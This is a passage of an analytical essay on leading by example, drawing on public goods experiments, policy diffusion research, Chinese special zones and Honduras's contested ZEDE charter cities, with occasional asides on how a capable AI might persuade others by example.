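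In *Leading-by-example*, Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023) pooled the data from 14 such experiments. In each, the experimenters picked a leader at random, who contributed in view of the others. She had no private information, so she could not be signalling the value of the pot. Eleven of the experiments, with 369 groups, also included groups without a leader. Having a leader raised the share of their tokens that players contributed by 11 to 13 percentage points. On average, leaders contributed about 60% of their tokens, followers about 48%, and players in leaderless groups about 38%.

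These groups stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds, which probably explains why a leader helped here but not among the Nottingham strangers who all knew the return. If a follower holds back in a lasting group, the leader may give less in the next round.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin explain the effect with a model containing two kinds of people. Free riders don't mind earning more than others. Conditional cooperators do, but they dislike being taken advantage of at least as much, so they contribute only if they expect few enough free riders in the group. A leader who contributes first shows that at least one member will not free-ride, which may be enough to get the conditional cooperators to contribute too. Even a selfish leader may then contribute, if enough others will follow to make it profitable for her.

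Huck and Rey-Biel (2006), in *Endogenous Leadership in Teams*, get a similar result by assuming that people dislike working much more or much less than their teammates. Other things being equal, such a team produces most when its least productive member leads. If people are like this, being the most capable member of a group does not qualify someone to set its example.

A second meta-analysis of public goods experiments, by Eichenseer (2023), found that followers contribute about 79% of what the leader does. Leaders therefore earn less than their followers, which researchers call the leader's curse, but they are not usually worse off than the average player in a group without a leader. Putting Eisenkopf and Kölpin's averages into the four-player game above gives a rough estimate. The leader would earn about 24.3 tokens a round, slightly less than the 24.6 everyone would earn in a leaderless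 group, while each follower would earn about 26.7. Eichenseer also found that only a small proportion of people are willing to lead.

Individual experiments differ a good deal from these averages. In a Norwegian experiment that Eisenkopf and Kölpin included, leaders contributed 85% and followers only 25%, which was still more than the 14% in groups without a leader. In a German experiment, groups with a leader contributed less than groups without one, 35% compared with 40%. Nearly all the participants were at European universities, so the averages may not hold elsewhere.

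Contributions in public goods games usually fall over the rounds. In the pooled data they fell more slowly in groups with a leader, but this difference disappears if one of the experiments is left out. The leader's effect on the level of contributions remains. Leaders did not cut their own contributions faster than followers did.

Group size matters more for anyone hoping to influence a whole society. Larger groups contributed more with or without a leader. Eisenkopf and Kölpin write in their summary that the overall effect grows with group size, but they estimate that a leader adds about 17 percentage points in a group of three and almost nothing in a group of six. In a larger group, one person's contribution is a weaker guide to what all the others will do. The evidence is thin, because most groups had three or four members and experimenters tend to set lower returns for larger ones. But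 it gives no reason to expect that an effect found among four students would carry over to millions of people. Eichenseer also found that leaders do better when they can reward and punish, which goes beyond leading by example, and worse when the role rotates often.

### When the leader's effort costs almost nothing

Neither Hermalin's model nor these experiments include a very capable actor, so applying them to one requires inference. Such an actor knows more that others don't, so they have more to gain from its example if they can trust it. But Hermalin's leader is believable because her effort is a sacrifice, and work that exhausts a person may take an advanced AI very little effort.

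Followers can still infer θ from the leader's effort when effort is easy for her, as long as they know how easy it is. Suppose that in the team of three, with θ still at 6, effort is a hundredth as burdensome for the leader as for the others. Her effort in the model then rises from 4 to about 204. Followers who know this about her divide her effort by 34 instead of by two thirds, and still get 6.

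Followers have to know the leader's cost of effort, though. If they don't, an effort of 204 might equally come from a leader with a θ of 3 whose effort costs her about a two-hundredth of what theirs costs them. They then can't tell whether she is doing so much because the project is promising or because effort is easy for her. People have a fair idea of how hard a week of night shifts is for a colleague, but very little idea of how hard anything is for an AI.

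Most jobs can also use only a limited amount of effort. A hospital, for example, needs only so much scheduling. If the leader can usefully do at most 4, she will do 4 unless θ is close to zero, so her followers learn almost nothing from seeing it. An AI that runs one hospital tirelessly might do so because the method is excellent or because running a hospital takes it little effort.

Reciprocity may weaken for the same reason. A follower who matches a contribution is responding to someone who gave something up, and may feel no urge to reciprocate when the actor gave up nothing. Separate experiments have examined how people treat AI players in these games.

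The actor might restore the signal by sacrificing something it does value, as in Hermalin's second device, where the leader gives up part of her payoff. *Leadership in Teams*, another account of Meidinger and Villeval's experiment, reports that this sacrifice worked as a truthful signal when the follower did not receive the money, but not when the follower did. A gift may look like an attempt to buy cooperation, whatever the giver knows. So an AI that gave money to the other hospitals might convince them less than one that gave up the same amount without their receiving it.

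Giving something up for nothing is wasteful, and it is a poor signal if the actor has plenty left. It would be better for the actor to lose little if its method works and a lot if it fails. The AI could agree in advance to lose computing time, or its permission to run any more hospitals, if infection rates don't fall by a set date. This would convince the hospitals only if they had reason, beyond the AI's own word, to think it cares about what it might lose. Somebody else would also have to hold the stake and judge the results, because the AI would risk nothing if it could quietly take the computing time back.

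None of this is necessary when people can check the result themselves. A computer-verified proof is just as convincing if it took only a minute to find. A method for running hospitals is harder to judge, because other hospitals can count the infections at the first one to use it but can't tell from that how many they would have themselves.

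## When do governments copy what works elsewhere?

A government that sees a policy succeed abroad has to guess how well it would work at home, just as the hospitals had to guess about the AI's method. Researchers who study such decisions can see that a government adopted a policy, but they seldom know why.

When two neighbouring American states pass bicycle helmet laws a year apart, legislators in the second may have noticed that head injuries fell in the first. But both states may instead have had a bad year for accidents, been visited by the same lobbyist, or faced a federal threat to withhold road money. The second state has learned from the first only if the fall in injuries persuaded it. Comparative researchers call a version of this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Countries are seldom independent of one another, as Gilardi notes, so when ten have the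 same law, nine may have copied it from the other one.

### Separating copying from coincidence

To work out why governments copy a policy, researchers usually look for a pattern that one explanation predicts better than the others. If governments learn, policies with good results should spread faster than policies with bad ones. If they compete, they should react most to countries that sell the same goods to the same customers. If they emulate, they should be more likely to adopt a policy as more countries, or more prestigious ones, adopt it.

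Many studies check whether a policy spreads between neighbours, but neighbours share newspapers, customers and problems, so this pattern fits almost any explanation of why the policy spread. *Theorizing policy diffusion* (Blatter, Portmann and Rausis, 2021) cites a review which found that researchers had used the same measures for different mechanisms and had also measured the same mechanism in different ways.

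Blatter and colleagues criticize the mechanisms themselves, calling learning, competition, emulation and coercion a "patchy set". Researchers collected the four from earlier studies instead of deriving them from a theory. In three of them, governments mostly calculate their interests, so emulation has to cover everything to do with norms and identity. Only coercion allows for one government being stronger than another. This is a gap for anyone studying a superior actor, whose followers are unequal to it even when nobody forces them. Blatter and colleagues would instead sort cases by what motivates governments: interests, rights, ideology or recognition. These categories overlap less in theory, but motives are no easier to observe than mechanisms.

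A more direct solution is to choose at random which governments hear about a policy. If those governments then adopt it more often than the rest, a shared problem or a common lobbyist can't explain the difference, because random selection spreads these evenly between the two groups.

### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazil suits such a study because voters elect mayors directly and mayors have wide powers over local policy. The researchers worked through the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body whose conferences draw thousands of local politicians.

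The first experiment tested whether officials want research and believe it. At 14 conferences, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each then received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could spend some to learn what a real study had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth about US$36, and 99% offered something. Most participants got the results free whatever they offered, so the researchers could also see how less keen officials responded.

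After seeing a study, officials on average gave about two thirds of the weight to their original guess and one third to the new result. An official who expected a gain of 0.5 standard deviations and read about a gain of 0.2 (about the gain from an extra year of Brazilian high school) would end up at about 0.4. Officials did not give good news more weight than bad, or favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

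Officials trusted larger studies more, but not by enough. Under standard statistical assumptions, a Colombian study of 1,420 children deserved about 11 times as much weight, relative to the official's own guess, as a Jamaican study of 130. Officials gave it 1.8 times as much. The averages also include the 28% of officials who did not change their estimate and the 15% who moved it away from the evidence, although rounding explains some of these cases. Officials did not prefer studies from Colombia and Jamaica to studies from the United States, so they did not seem to think that an example had to come from somewhere as poor as Brazil.

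Changing what a town does is harder than changing its mayor's mind, so the second experiment followed 1,818 municipalities whose mayors attended a national convention in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A local presenter explained that simple letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked in several trials. In Peru, such letters had raised compliance by 10%, and by 20% when they included a statement that most people pay on time. The mayors took home a short summary. Nobody paid them to use the letters or penalised them if they did not, so the session was a case of open teaching.

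Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points. Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, so the mayors were probably not just trying to please the researchers. Tax officials in municipalities whose mayors had attended also had more accurate beliefs about what the letters could achieve, which suggests that the information had spread beyond the mayors.

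The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about zero to 21 points. It also applies only to the 38% of invited mayors who attended. Across all invited mayors, the average increase was about 4 points. An actor that leads by example can invite others but can't make them attend, so the smaller number is a better guide to what it could expect.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that information alone can change policy. Some mayors were not sending reminder letters because they did not know how well the letters worked, and they started when they found out. But reminder letters were a nearly ideal policy to spread this way. They are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and they bring in money that the mayor can spend. The speaker also had the backing of an organisation the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues do not claim that a costly or divisive policy would spread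 in the same way.

They also could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked equally well. If so, some of the mayors were deferring to experts rather than learning from results. Mayors would act the same way in either case as long as the experts were right, but those who defer would follow bad advice just as readily.

### When the evidence comes from the government's own trial

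Governments do not always act even on results they produced themselves. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, went back to 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments apply psychology. Most trials compared versions of a letter or email, such as a simpler notice asking drivers to pay overdue fines. The new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

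These cities had almost every advantage a follower could have: they had chosen the problem, helped design the letter, cleared it with their lawyers and tried it on their own residents. Yet they kept using the new version after only 27% of the trials. The rate was 30% when the new version had clearly done better than the old one and 25% when it had done worse. There were too few trials to rule out a moderate effect of the evidence. Cities adopted the most effective third of the new versions more often than the least effective third (38% against 17%), but this difference could be due to chance.

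Whether the city was already sending a letter or email mattered far more. When the trial changed an existing one, the city kept the new wording in 14 of 21 cases. When the trial introduced a new one, the city kept it in 6 of 52 cases and otherwise generally sent nothing. The gap between these rates was 55 percentage points, while the academics and behavioural specialists whom the researchers asked to predict the results expected 11.

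DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. An existing letter already has a budget, a schedule and someone whose job is to send it, so adopting better wording means editing a file. A new letter lasts only if somebody decides to make it part of the routine. Printing costs do not explain the difference, because it was similar for emails. The difference also appeared between departments of the same city. When the researchers asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful messages, the employees ranked attention from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

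The cities gained about a third of what they would have gained by adopting every effective message. The researchers reanalysed the Brazilian data and found a similar pattern. The session had a larger effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, though the researchers note that another model could also explain this. An actor that wants others to copy it may therefore do better with a modest improvement to something they already do than with a larger one that requires a new routine.

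### Do successes spread more than failures?

*States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) tested whether governments copy each other's successes, which neither of the studies above shows. It used the Children's Health Insurance Program, under which American states cover children from poorer families. Each state designed its own version, and one measure of a version's success was whether it reduced the share of poor children without insurance.

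Volden paired every state with every other state in each year from 1998 to 2001 and asked whether the first had changed its programme to be more like the second's. He found that states systematically moved towards those with good results and not towards those with bad ones. Coincidence or a shared problem is a less likely explanation for such a pattern than for a single case of growing similarity. Success mattered especially for changes that lowered a programme's costs, and for changes made by legislatures rather than administrative agencies.

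This supports leading by example, but it concerns one programme over four years. In *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, Gilardi (2010) applied the same method to a more divisive policy, cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 rich countries. He tested whether a government was more likely to cut benefits if another country's cuts had been followed by lower unemployment or by electoral gains for its governing party. Across all governments together, neither outcome made a detectable difference.

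The results changed when he separated governments by party. For a government made up entirely of left-wing parties, a fall in unemployment elsewhere raised the probability of copying the cut by about 7 percentage points. Right-wing governments did not respond to unemployment results. Good election results elsewhere raised their probability of copying by about 4 percentage points, though this estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

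Gilardi attributes this to what each side already believed. Right-wing governments tended to think that lower benefits reduce unemployment, so they learned little from another country's jobs figures. They had more reason to worry about voters, since only 22.5% of people in a 13-country survey wanted to spend less on unemployment benefits. Left-wing governments doubted that cuts would work and needed evidence that they did. Gilardi assumed these beliefs based on the parties' ideologies and did not measure them. The cuts also may not have caused unemployment to fall, so a government that copied them might have learned something false.

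His argument holds even if politicians are rational. He imagines three policymakers who see the same figures suggesting that tax cuts raise revenue. One was already confident of this and hardly changes her mind. Another was sure that tax cuts lose money and now thinks they lose less than she thought. A third had no firm view and now leans slightly towards cutting taxes. All three have used the evidence correctly, but they still disagree about what to do.

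A policy can also spread because it succeeded at something other than its stated purpose. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) describes a ban on burqas in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where almost the only people wearing them were rich tourists from the Middle East. In a referendum, 65.4% of voters approved the ban. Politicians in other cantons learned that the idea was popular and soon proposed similar bans. People disagree about whether the ban was a good policy, but its spread did not depend on whether it had solved a problem in Ticino. An actor that sets an example therefore cannot choose which results others will pay attention to.

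### Whose success is it?

American states are the classic place to study how governments copy each other. In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory, trying out new policies without risk to the rest of the country. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) examines how 602 state policies, on subjects from guns and abortion to wills and recycling, spread between the 1950s and 2020.

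For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, the researchers looked at which other states already had. Suppose 16 states have adopted it. The measure of nearness is close to 0 if 5 of the 15 nearest states are among them, which is about what chance would produce, and close to 1 if 10 are. The researchers built similar measures for states with similar populations and economies, a similar Republican share of the presidential vote, or the same party in control of the governorship and both houses of the legislature. They then estimated how well each measure predicts adoption in a given year, holding the others constant. A higher number in the table means a stronger prediction.

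| States already adopting are similar in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party in control | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

In the 2010s, a typical state had about a 5% chance of adopting a given policy in a given year. Raising the measure of party control from 0 to 1 would increase that chance to about 9%, while the same change in nearness would increase it from 5% to about 7%. In the 1970s, the same change in party control would have increased the typical chance only from 3% to about 3.4%. These party control figures apply to states that one party runs. Where the parties share power, adoption by other divided states does not predict whether a state will adopt a policy.

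Over the second half of the twentieth century as a whole, nearness and similar voter preferences were the best predictors of whether one government would copy another, though the pattern varied by decade and fit the 1980s poorly. Since 2000, party has been the best predictor. Nearness still matters about as much as it ever did, so party has added to the older influences rather than replacing them.

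Voters' opinions do not seem to explain why party matters so much, though voters may have sorted themselves so that states run by the same party now want the same things. DellaVigna and Kim checked this by adding survey data on voters' policy views, along with migration between states as a stand-in for flows of information. In the 33 states with enough survey data, this reduced the estimate for nearness since 2000 from 0.22 to 0.09, but the estimate for party control only from 0.58 to 0.55.

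US states' decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, became more partisan between 1966 and 2014. When the federal government first offered to share the programme's cost in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and how a state voted did not predict when it joined. In 2014 the federal government offered to fund an extension of the programme to more people, paying the whole cost for the first few years and 90% after that. Democratic states mostly accepted at once, while many Republican states delayed or refused, although a larger share of their residents would have qualified. In those states, generous funding and the chance to learn from other states' experience did not overcome party loyalty.

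These estimates are descriptive and do not prove that states were copying one another. States run by the same party may get their bills from the same source, such as the American Legislative Exchange Council, which gives legislators ready-made texts. DellaVigna and Kim come closer to showing cause and effect by examining what happened when one party took full control of a state. Between 1990 and 2020, such a change made the state about 2 percentage points more likely each year to adopt a policy that leaned the new government's way, relative to one that leaned the other way. Between 1950 and 1989, it had no such effect. This is good evidence that parties now affect which policies states adopt, but it does not show whether states consider each other's results when adopting them.

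The researchers could judge effectiveness only for the few dozen policies whose effects economists had studied. Since 2000, party control has predicted the spread of effective policies (0.59) about as well as that of ineffective ones (0.62). There is no sign here that good policies cross party lines more easily than bad ones. But many states made their decisions before the economists published, so this doesn't prove that they ignored known results.

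For a superior actor, this means that where it succeeds can matter more than how large the success is. DellaVigna and Kim simulated a policy that starts in California. With their estimates for the 1990s, it spreads mainly to other western states. With those for the 2010s, it spreads to the Northeast and along the Pacific coast to Oregon and Washington, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. If an AI had a better way of running hospitals and tried it only in California, improving the results there even further might do less to persuade Utah than a smaller success in a Republican state.

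Keeping the method from becoming one party's cause would also help, though this may be beyond the actor's control. The Brazilian mayors heard about reminder letters from a nonpartisan host, and the letters weren't associated with any party. Party also made no difference to how American vaccination laws spread for decades from 1980. They spread between states that were close together or had similar populations. But when states began to respond to COVID-19, party control became an especially strong predictor of which ones closed schools or required masks.

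## Do special economic zones and charter cities change the countries around them?

A government that is unsure whether a policy used abroad would work at home can try it in one part of its territory. Many do this with special economic zones, areas that have their own, usually lighter, rules on trade, tax or business. A charter city is a more ambitious version, a new city with its own rules and administration that people choose to join. Supporters often promise that these zones and cities will transform the surrounding country, which could happen in two quite different ways.

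A zone may enrich its neighbours, because its factories hire people from nearby villages and buy from local suppliers, or officials elsewhere in the country may see that it is doing well and adopt its rules. Only the second effect is leading by example. Either can occur without the other, since a zone could double incomes in the next town without any official changing a rule, and a province a thousand kilometres away could adopt a good rule without ever having sold the zone anything. Researchers have mostly measured the first effect, because satellites and household surveys can track wealth but can't show where a government got an idea.

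### Hong Kong, Shenzhen and the rest of China

China offers the best evidence that a zone's rules can spread. In the late 1970s Hong Kong was a British colony with low taxes and free trade, far richer than Guangdong, the Chinese province across the border. Tens of thousands of people a year were leaving Guangdong illegally to live in Hong Kong. In 1979 the province's leaders asked the central government for more freedom to trade and attract foreign investors. The central government approved four special zones the next year, and the largest, Shenzhen, bordered Hong Kong.

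Shenzhen's land market shows how a rule could spread from Hong Kong to a special economic zone and then to the rest of China. The Chinese state allocated land to users without charge, and the constitution banned selling or leasing it. Hong Kong's government owned nearly all the land there and sold fixed-term leases on it, which paid for much of the colony's public spending. Shenzhen's officials studied this system, and in December 1987 they auctioned the right to use a plot for 50 years. A few months later China amended its constitution to allow such sales, and they became a major source of money for cities across the country.

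Hong Kong led by example, since its colonial government used neither payments nor threats to get China to copy it. But Guangdong was also losing workers to Hong Kong, so the two were partly competing. Hong Kong companies brought much of Shenzhen's early investment, machinery and management, and they stood to profit by teaching it, so Shenzhen had closer access to its model than most followers get.

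The spread of Shenzhen's policies to the rest of China depended heavily on authority. Deng Xiaoping, the country's most powerful leader, visited the zone in 1984 and declared it a success, and Beijing then opened 14 coastal cities to foreign investment. It extended similar privileges to many inland cities after he toured the south again in 1992. Mayors could not copy Shenzhen's tax rates on their own, because only the central government could grant them. The Communist Party, which appoints local leaders, could also order mayors to follow Shenzhen even if they did not admire it.

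So the central leadership was the most important follower. Some of its members, including the influential Chen Yun, distrusted the zones, and Shenzhen's growth gave Deng an argument to use against these skeptics. Once the leadership had made up its mind, it could use its powers to spread what it had learned, as a hospital board can with its staff. Frick and Rodríguez-Pose (2019), in *Are special economic zones in emerging countries a catalyst for the growth*, note that the Chinese zones encouraged reform across the country, but that critics blame the zones for regional imbalances.

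### Experiments that flatter the policy

Shenzhen had unusual advantages from the start. It was next to Hong Kong, and its government badly wanted it to succeed. Anyone copying its rules in a poor inland province had reason to expect weaker results.

Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, show that this problem runs through four decades of Chinese policymaking. Since 1980, central ministries have regularly tried policies in a few places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. The researchers used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 such experiments by 98 ministries and commissions, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago.

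Wang and Yang found that the ministries mostly tried policies in places that were better off than average. An earlier version of their paper, published in 2021, puts the share of experiments with this bias at more than 80%. They trace much of the bias to conflicting incentives between levels of government. The country as a whole benefits from learning how a policy works in ordinary places, but the officials involved are concerned about their careers.

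Local politicians also gave the experiments extra money and attention to help them succeed, which they could not do everywhere once the policy became national. When the central government judged the results, it did not fully account for this extra effort or for how the places were chosen.

Suppose a training scheme raises incomes by 6% in a pilot city, but 2 points of that come from the city's existing wealth and another 2 from the mayor's special efforts. The rest of the country should then expect a gain of only 2%. A government that corrects for only half of these advantages will expect 4%, and may choose this scheme over one that would have raised incomes by 3%.

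Choosing the sites by lottery would remove the first bias. The second is more difficult to remove, because local officials try harder when they know their superiors are watching. Beijing had more practice at running such trials than any other government and could order the national rollout, but that power did not help it read the results correctly. An AI looking for hospitals to try its method would face both biases even if it reported every figure honestly. The most eager and best-funded hospitals would probably volunteer first, and their staff would know that others were watching.

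### Copying between Chinese cities, and its decline

Policies in China also spread without an official experiment. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced where 115,679 policy terms first appeared in 3.7 million policy documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of new policies began with local governments. Roughly two thirds of these spread to several other prefectures, the large districts below a province, within three years. The central government eventually took up nearly a quarter of them as national pilots or directives.

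This is a lot of imitation for a country with such a powerful central government, but good results may not have caused most of it. After the politician who had created a policy left office, other places adopted it at a rate about 40% lower, though a policy does not work any worse because its creator has left. Luo and colleagues infer that officials were promoting their own policies to earn political credit, which means that much of the spread depended on persuasion.

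Cities were less likely to copy each other when their leaders had similar ages, education and careers, and so were competing for the same promotions. Copying a rival's policy would mean admitting it was better, which would help the rival. People may therefore be more willing to follow an example set by an actor they aren't competing with. This might favour a very capable AI, unless the people it could help see it as a competitor for their jobs.

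Policymaking became more centralised after 2013. The share of policies that local governments took from the centre rose by about 30%, and the average central directive reached nearly three times as many prefectures as before. Local governments also became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word instead of adapting them. Local officials' incentives had changed. Before 2013, officials who were more innovative than their peers were more likely to be promoted, by about 8% for each standard deviation of innovation. Afterwards this advantage disappeared, and officials who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly gained an advantage of about the same size.

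Industrial policies that came from the top matched local industries and private investment 18% to 22% less well than those that did not. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing had told them to, and the farms were unprofitable. Central orders could in principle have done some good by forcing rivals to adopt each other's better ideas, but the researchers estimate that the costs of centralisation outweighed its benefits by more than four to one, with about 400 billion yuan in lost output. The total depends on how they measured whether a policy suited a place, and it covers only industrial policy. Still, it is a reason to prefer example even when control is available, because a city that is free to refuse a policy can use its local knowledge.

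### What zones do for the people next door

Governments elsewhere have copied special economic zones. The number of zones grew from 176 in 47 countries in 1986 to 3,500 in 130 countries in 2006 (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019, *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries*). By 2019 there were more than 7,000.

Zones have spread much faster than evidence that they work. Few countries publish reliable figures on them, so Frick and Rodríguez-Pose measured growth using satellite images of lights at night. For 346 zones in 22 countries, they tested whether the surrounding area within 10, 20 and 50 kilometres, excluding the zone itself, brightened more around zones that had brightened more. They controlled for the area's initial brightness and for conditions such as schooling and distance from a large city.

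Areas around fast-growing zones grew faster, but the effect weakened steadily with distance and reached no further than about 50 kilometres. Zones in remote places helped nearby areas less. The method can't fully rule out a common cause, such as a new port that benefited both the zone and the towns around it.

A later study of Africa, *How Special Economic Zones promote household wealth in Africa* (Abagna, Hornok and Mulyukova, 2025), has a stronger design and finds an even smaller reach. It uses household surveys from ten countries with about half of the continent's people. Because zones opened in different years, the study could compare families near a new zone with families equally near the site of a zone that had not yet opened. Night lights in the two kinds of place had followed similar trends before the zones opened.

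Households within 10 kilometres of a zone became noticeably wealthier. The gain was similar to the wealth difference associated with owning a computer in Nigeria in 2008. Poorer and richer households both benefited, and existing residents gained about as much as newcomers. More young women also finished secondary school. Beyond 10 kilometres, Abagna and colleagues found no significant effect in either direction.

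These improvements in people's lives are real, but they seem to have come from jobs and better services. If the zones had led governments to change national rules, the benefits would not have stopped at 10 kilometres. However, neither study set out to measure such changes, and comparing places near the zones with places farther away would miss a reform that helped the whole country equally.

A zone may even delay reform. Exporters often have the most to gain from lower tariffs and faster customs, but once they can get these by moving into the zone, they have less reason to press for them nationally.

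Frick and colleagues also compared the zones with one another to see which did best. Growth was hard to sustain after the early years, and attempts to move into more advanced technology often disappointed. Larger zones did better, as did those in low-cost locations close to big cities and large markets. Tax breaks and other incentives had no consistent relationship with how fast zones grew, though they may still matter in particular places. These results suggest that a successful zone is hard to copy, because a government can easily adopt its tax breaks but can't reproduce advantages of location such as being next to Hong Kong.

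### Romer's case for charter cities

Paul Romer, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize, proposed charter cities in 2009 as a way to use Hong Kong's example deliberately. He argued that many countries stay poor because of bad rules, which their leaders can't easily change. Reform threatens people who profit from the existing rules, and investors doubt that the next government will keep this one's promises. A new city on empty land avoids the first problem because nobody there has to give anything up, and only people who like its rules need to move in.

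Romer proposed solving the second problem with a foreign guarantor. One country would provide the land, people could come from there or elsewhere, and a third country that investors already trusted would enforce the city's charter. For example, he suggested that Canada might run a city at Guantánamo Bay by agreement with Cuba. He thought that Britain, through Hong Kong's influence on China, may have done more to reduce world poverty than all the aid programmes of the previous century.

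Like Nozick's competing communities, this more practical proposal relies on people's ability to choose. Choice played a large part in Hong Kong's growth, because millions of its residents were migrants or their children. But Britain had acquired the colony by war and treaty in the nineteenth century, and its residents had little say over who governed them. Romer wanted the same kind of city with consent in place of conquest, which raises the question of whose consent is enough. The people who move in agree to the rules, but the host country also gives up authority over part of its territory, and most of its citizens never individually agree to that.

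In 2008 Romer discussed his idea for a charter city with Madagascar's president, Marc Ravalomanana, who was interested. Late that year the public learned of a separate plan to lease 1.3 million hectares, about half of the country's arable land, to the South Korean company Daewoo Logistics for 99 years. Anger at the lease added to other complaints against the president, and he lost power in March 2009 after mass protests and an army revolt. His successor cancelled the lease, and the charter city plan went no further. Any charter city would also have needed a large piece of land under foreign influence, though the protests were not about Romer's proposal.

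### Honduras since 2011

Honduras went much further in 2011, when its Congress amended the constitution to allow "special development regions" based on Romer's idea. According to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history hostile to the project, opponents gathered signatures across the country and filed more than 50 constitutional challenges. A lawyers' association formally accused the president, the head of Congress and 126 deputies of treason. Romer had agreed to help oversee the regions but withdrew in September 2012, complaining that the government had made an agreement with a private developer without telling him. The Supreme Court struck down the law the next month.

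In December 2012 Congress removed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber, all of whom had opposed the law. It then passed a second constitutional amendment in January 2013 and a detailed law that autumn to create the Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). Tercera Información calls the removal of the judges a technical coup that cleared the way for the zones. Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 2/3/25* (2025), a newsletter sympathetic to charter cities, agrees that the ruling party packed the court but says it did so for other reasons. On either account, the judges who approved the new zones in 2014 owed their seats to the party that wanted the zones.

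The new law left out the foreign government that Romer had proposed to involve. Private companies would develop the zones under a committee that the Honduran executive had appointed. The best-known zone, Próspera, opened around 2020 on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-American financier, founded it, and its backers include investment funds led by Peter Thiel and Sam Altman. Businesses there can choose among the regulations of several dozen countries or propose their own. Everyone who enters must accept an "Agreement of Coexistence", and full residency costs $130 a year, according to Próspera.

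Xiomara Castro, a left-wing opponent of the zones, won the presidency in 2021, and Congress voted to repeal the law in 2022. That December the developers filed a case against Honduras at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body at the World Bank. They are seeking US$10.7 billion, more than a quarter of what Honduras produces in a year. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but that did not end the case.

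On 20 September 2024 a new Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. The court's spokesman said it would still have to explain what should happen to existing zones (Stabroek News, *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional*, 2024). Deloitte's *Legal Alert 05 24* describes the ruling as retroactive, meaning the law is treated as invalid from the start.

The next president, Nasry Asfura, belongs to the party that had created the zones. He took Honduras back into ICSID, and its renewed membership began on 16 August 2026 (Mason, 2026, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*). On 17 July, his economy minister had signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, Próspera's technical secretary. Critics say the agreement recognises the zone as a representative of Honduras to foreign investors.

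Two months later another part of the state accused Colindres of treason. The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, filed a criminal complaint against him and Alberto Hernández Franks, who had taken an oath as Próspera's "Civil Prosecutor". The complaint also alleges usurpation of public functions, Quintero (2026) reports in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*. Aspra argued that no appointment under the zones' law could be valid, because the court had struck down the law from its origin. The complaint is not a charge, and prosecutors have to decide whether to act on it. Próspera proposed talks with the attorney general and other institutions the next day, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

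The arbitration was still going on, and the tribunal planned to visit Roatán and the mainland city of La Ceiba in October to inspect the investments.

### The developers' case

The developers argue that they did what Honduras asked. In Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025), their main submission to the tribunal, they say the government advertised the zones around the world, invited Próspera's founders to invest, and guaranteed them a stable legal framework for 50 years. They also point out that the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2014. A company can't build a city if each new congress is free to cancel it, which is why Romer wanted a foreign guarantor.

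They add that Honduran law protects rights that people acquired under an earlier law, even after a court or congress removes that law. Próspera's *Potential consequences of declaring the ZEDE law unconstitutional with retroactive effect* (2024) credits the law with more than 8,000 well-paid jobs, but Próspera is an interested party and the figure covers more than its own zone. Pirate Wires' *What happens when your city is deemed illegal* reports that Próspera had 235 startups, over 950 employees, 1,700 "citizens" and more than $100 million from investors at about the time of the ruling.

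These numbers are too small to show whether the rules would suit a country of more than ten million people. The legal dispute also makes them hard to interpret, because slow growth might reflect poor rules or investors' fear that Honduras would close the zone. There is no sign so far that Honduras has adopted Próspera's rules for the rest of the country.

### The critics' case

Honduran critics deny that the country ever properly agreed to the zones. They say a government that came to power in the aftermath of the 2009 coup gave away sovereignty it had no right to give, and had to remove judges to do so. Prensa Latina's *Honduras in 2024 amid repeal of ZEDE* quotes Castro welcoming the court's ruling by saying that Hondurans should not "sell the territory in parts".

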